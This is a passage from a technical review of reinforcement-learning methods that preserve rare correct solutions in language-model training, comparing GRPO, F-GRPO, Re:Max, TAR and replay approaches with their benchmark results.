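Large weights on rare answers can also make updates unstable. An answer that appears once in a group of 64 gets a weight of 64. The method therefore sets a minimum on the estimated probability, but a high minimum weakens the correction. On the causal graphs, the share of valid answers found ranged from 18% to 44% across different group sizes and minimums, with no steady trend in either. The scaling would also amplify a checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly accepts one strange response, that response gets as much total credit as all the As in its group.

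The method also needs a rule for when two responses count as the same answer. This is easy for a molecule or a graph. If written proofs are compared by exact text, nearly every response is different, so each makes up 1/G of a group of G. All the correct ones then get the same weight, which GRPO's normalisation cancels, so the scaling has no effect. Grouping proofs by final answer is too coarse, because it would count an algebraic proof and a geometric proof of the same result as one.

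### Smaller updates on easy prompts

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, avoid this difficulty by using only the number of correct responses in a group. They start from the chance that a group changes the model but contains no B. For a pass rate P and a rare answer with probability w, a group of N samples has mixed rewards and misses that answer with probability

(1 − w)^N − (P − w)^N − (1 − P)^N

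In the example, the chance that a group's update reinforces A without any sample of B is 48% for groups of two, 97% for groups of eight and 37% for groups of 1,000. Very small groups often have identical rewards, which leave the model unchanged, and very large groups usually contain B. Developers commonly use sizes in between, where most updates reinforce A without any sample of B.

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by

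(1 − share of correct responses)^γ

With γ = 0.5, the setting that worked best in most of the reported runs, the update is scaled to 94% of its size for a group with one correct response in eight and to 35% for a group with seven. The multiplier is the same for A and B, so it cannot make B more common relative to A. It slows the loss of B by shrinking updates on prompts the model already solves with A.

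The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics sets and, in the last two columns, on three tests of science, logic and following instructions:

| Training | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@256 | Other pass@1 | Other pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 18.0 | 67.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 17.7 | 61.7 |
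| GRPO, groups of 8, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 16.4 | 57.9 |
| GRPO, groups of 8, KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 60.0 |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 63.3 |

F-GRPO matched the pass@256 that GRPO reached with groups four times as large. Across three models and three training algorithms, it raised pass@256 on mathematics in all nine cases, by 3.9 points on average, without lowering pass@1.

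However, simpler changes produced much of the same benefit on mathematics. A lower learning rate alone recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO gained there, though only 2.0 of the 7.4 points on the other tests. Part of F-GRPO's advantage on mathematics therefore comes from changing the model less. Training with groups of two gave the highest pass@256 on mathematics, above even the base model's, but lowered pass@1 by about one point compared with groups of eight. Differential smoothing also beat F-GRPO on pass@256 (73.8 on mathematics and 68.3 on the other tests) but had a lower pass@1.

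Plyusov and colleagues also collected correct solutions that were improbable under the base model and measured how much their NLL rose during training. It rose by 0.68 with GRPO and groups of eight, by 0.46 with F-GRPO and by 0.19 with groups of two. F-GRPO thus reduced the loss of rare solutions but did not prevent it. Raising γ may improve pass@256 further but lower pass@1 somewhat.

### Replaying stored answers

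All the methods so far depend on the model still sampling the rare answer. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulates what happens when the model stops sampling it regularly. The toy policy had 300 possible responses, including two sets of equally rewarded correct ones. In 92% of 900 runs, one set became so rare that a group of samples contained fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those sets recovered within the next 200 updates.

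Storing a correct answer when the model first produces it removes this dependence. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on ModeBench, a set of puzzles whose checker reports whether a response is correct and which kind of solution it contains. For example, two colourings of the same graph count as different solutions, as do two calculations that reach the same number. They measured diversity as the chance that two correct responses to a prompt contain different kinds of solution.

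They first trained Qwen2.5-3B without any stored answers, using three RL methods on five types of puzzle. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. One of the methods was MaxRL, so its focus on hard prompts did not generally preserve multiple solutions, as the calculation for B predicts. On the Python puzzles, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, that number fell to as few as 22.

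Their remedy, called Re:Max when combined with MaxRL, keeps one correct response for each kind of solution found so far. At regular intervals, training adds the loss

−average of (log p(y) / length of y)

over the stored responses to a prompt. This is the SFT loss again, on data that the model has written itself. Each kind of solution counts equally, however often the model finds it. Once the store holds both A and B, the loss pushes their logits by −0.1 and +0.499 in the example (before the division by length). B's push stays close to 0.5 however improbable it becomes.

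Adding replay to MaxRL or Dr. GRPO improved both diversity and pass@8, averaged over the five types of puzzle, at all three model sizes tested, from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The tests used new puzzles, so the models were not just repeating stored answers. With the smallest model, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% compared with Dr. GRPO and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. Replay that gave each kind of solution equal weight produced more diversity than replay that weighted solutions by how often the model had found them, most clearly on the graph, arithmetic and ingredient-planning puzzles.

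On the Python and ingredient puzzles, where the starting model's solutions were already varied, a KL penalty to that model preserved more diversity than replay did. Replay needs no extra sampling, but it adds a training update on up to 16 stored responses each time a prompt comes up.

On the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, coloured the graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts at 128 difficult problems, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. On Python problems with several hundred valid solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four of them. These results include no earlier version of the model, so they do not show how much of this lack of variety came from reward training.

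Training on stored answers can also make a model slightly worse. Li, Galhotra and Cardie built their store before RL by drawing 128 responses per problem from the starting model and keeping up to three varied correct ones. Adding an NLL loss on these responses to GRPO gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct an average pass@1 of 37.6% and pass@8 of 59.3% on six mathematics sets, compared with 37.9% and 60.2% for GRPO alone. Their method, TAR, applies the loss only when a stored response has become less likely than it was under the starting model, and mainly to the tokens that lost the most probability. It reached 41.2% and 61.1%.

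TAR also preserved individual solutions. Li, Galhotra and Cardie counted a correct solution as forgotten if its probability had fallen at least tenfold. With TAR, 0% to 4% of correct solutions were forgotten, including solutions to problems outside the training set, while GRPO caused far more forgetting. Responses from the TAR-trained model were still less varied than the starting model's on all three of the paper's measures, and the tests covered at most eight attempts.

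Whether constant replay helps or hurts probably depends on how much the model still has to learn. d'Aliberti and colleagues' small models were weak at the puzzles, so repeating their few successes also taught them the task. The mathematics models could already solve many of the problems, and constantly imitating old answers kept them close to where they started. When Li, Galhotra and Cardie replayed every stored response at full strength, the model hardly changed.

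Replay has to continue throughout RL. *EliteReplay* (2026) describes a method that searches for a varied set of correct database queries and keeps training on them during GRPO. In 128 attempts per problem, a model trained this way found an average of 9.1 distinct correct strategies. A model fine-tuned on the same set only before GRPO found 3.0. Replaying ordinary correct samples from the base model throughout GRPO gave 7.4, so most of the benefit came from continuing the replay and a smaller part from the choice of examples.

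A store can hold only answers that a person or model has found. Re:Max drew 16 responses per prompt on each of eight passes, a total of 128, and TAR drew the same number before training. If B has a probability of one in a thousand, it has about a 12% chance of appearing in 128 samples. A developer who already knows B could add it by hand, but Li, Galhotra and Cardie warn that solutions written by people or stronger models may work less well, because the model being trained often assigns them very low probability.
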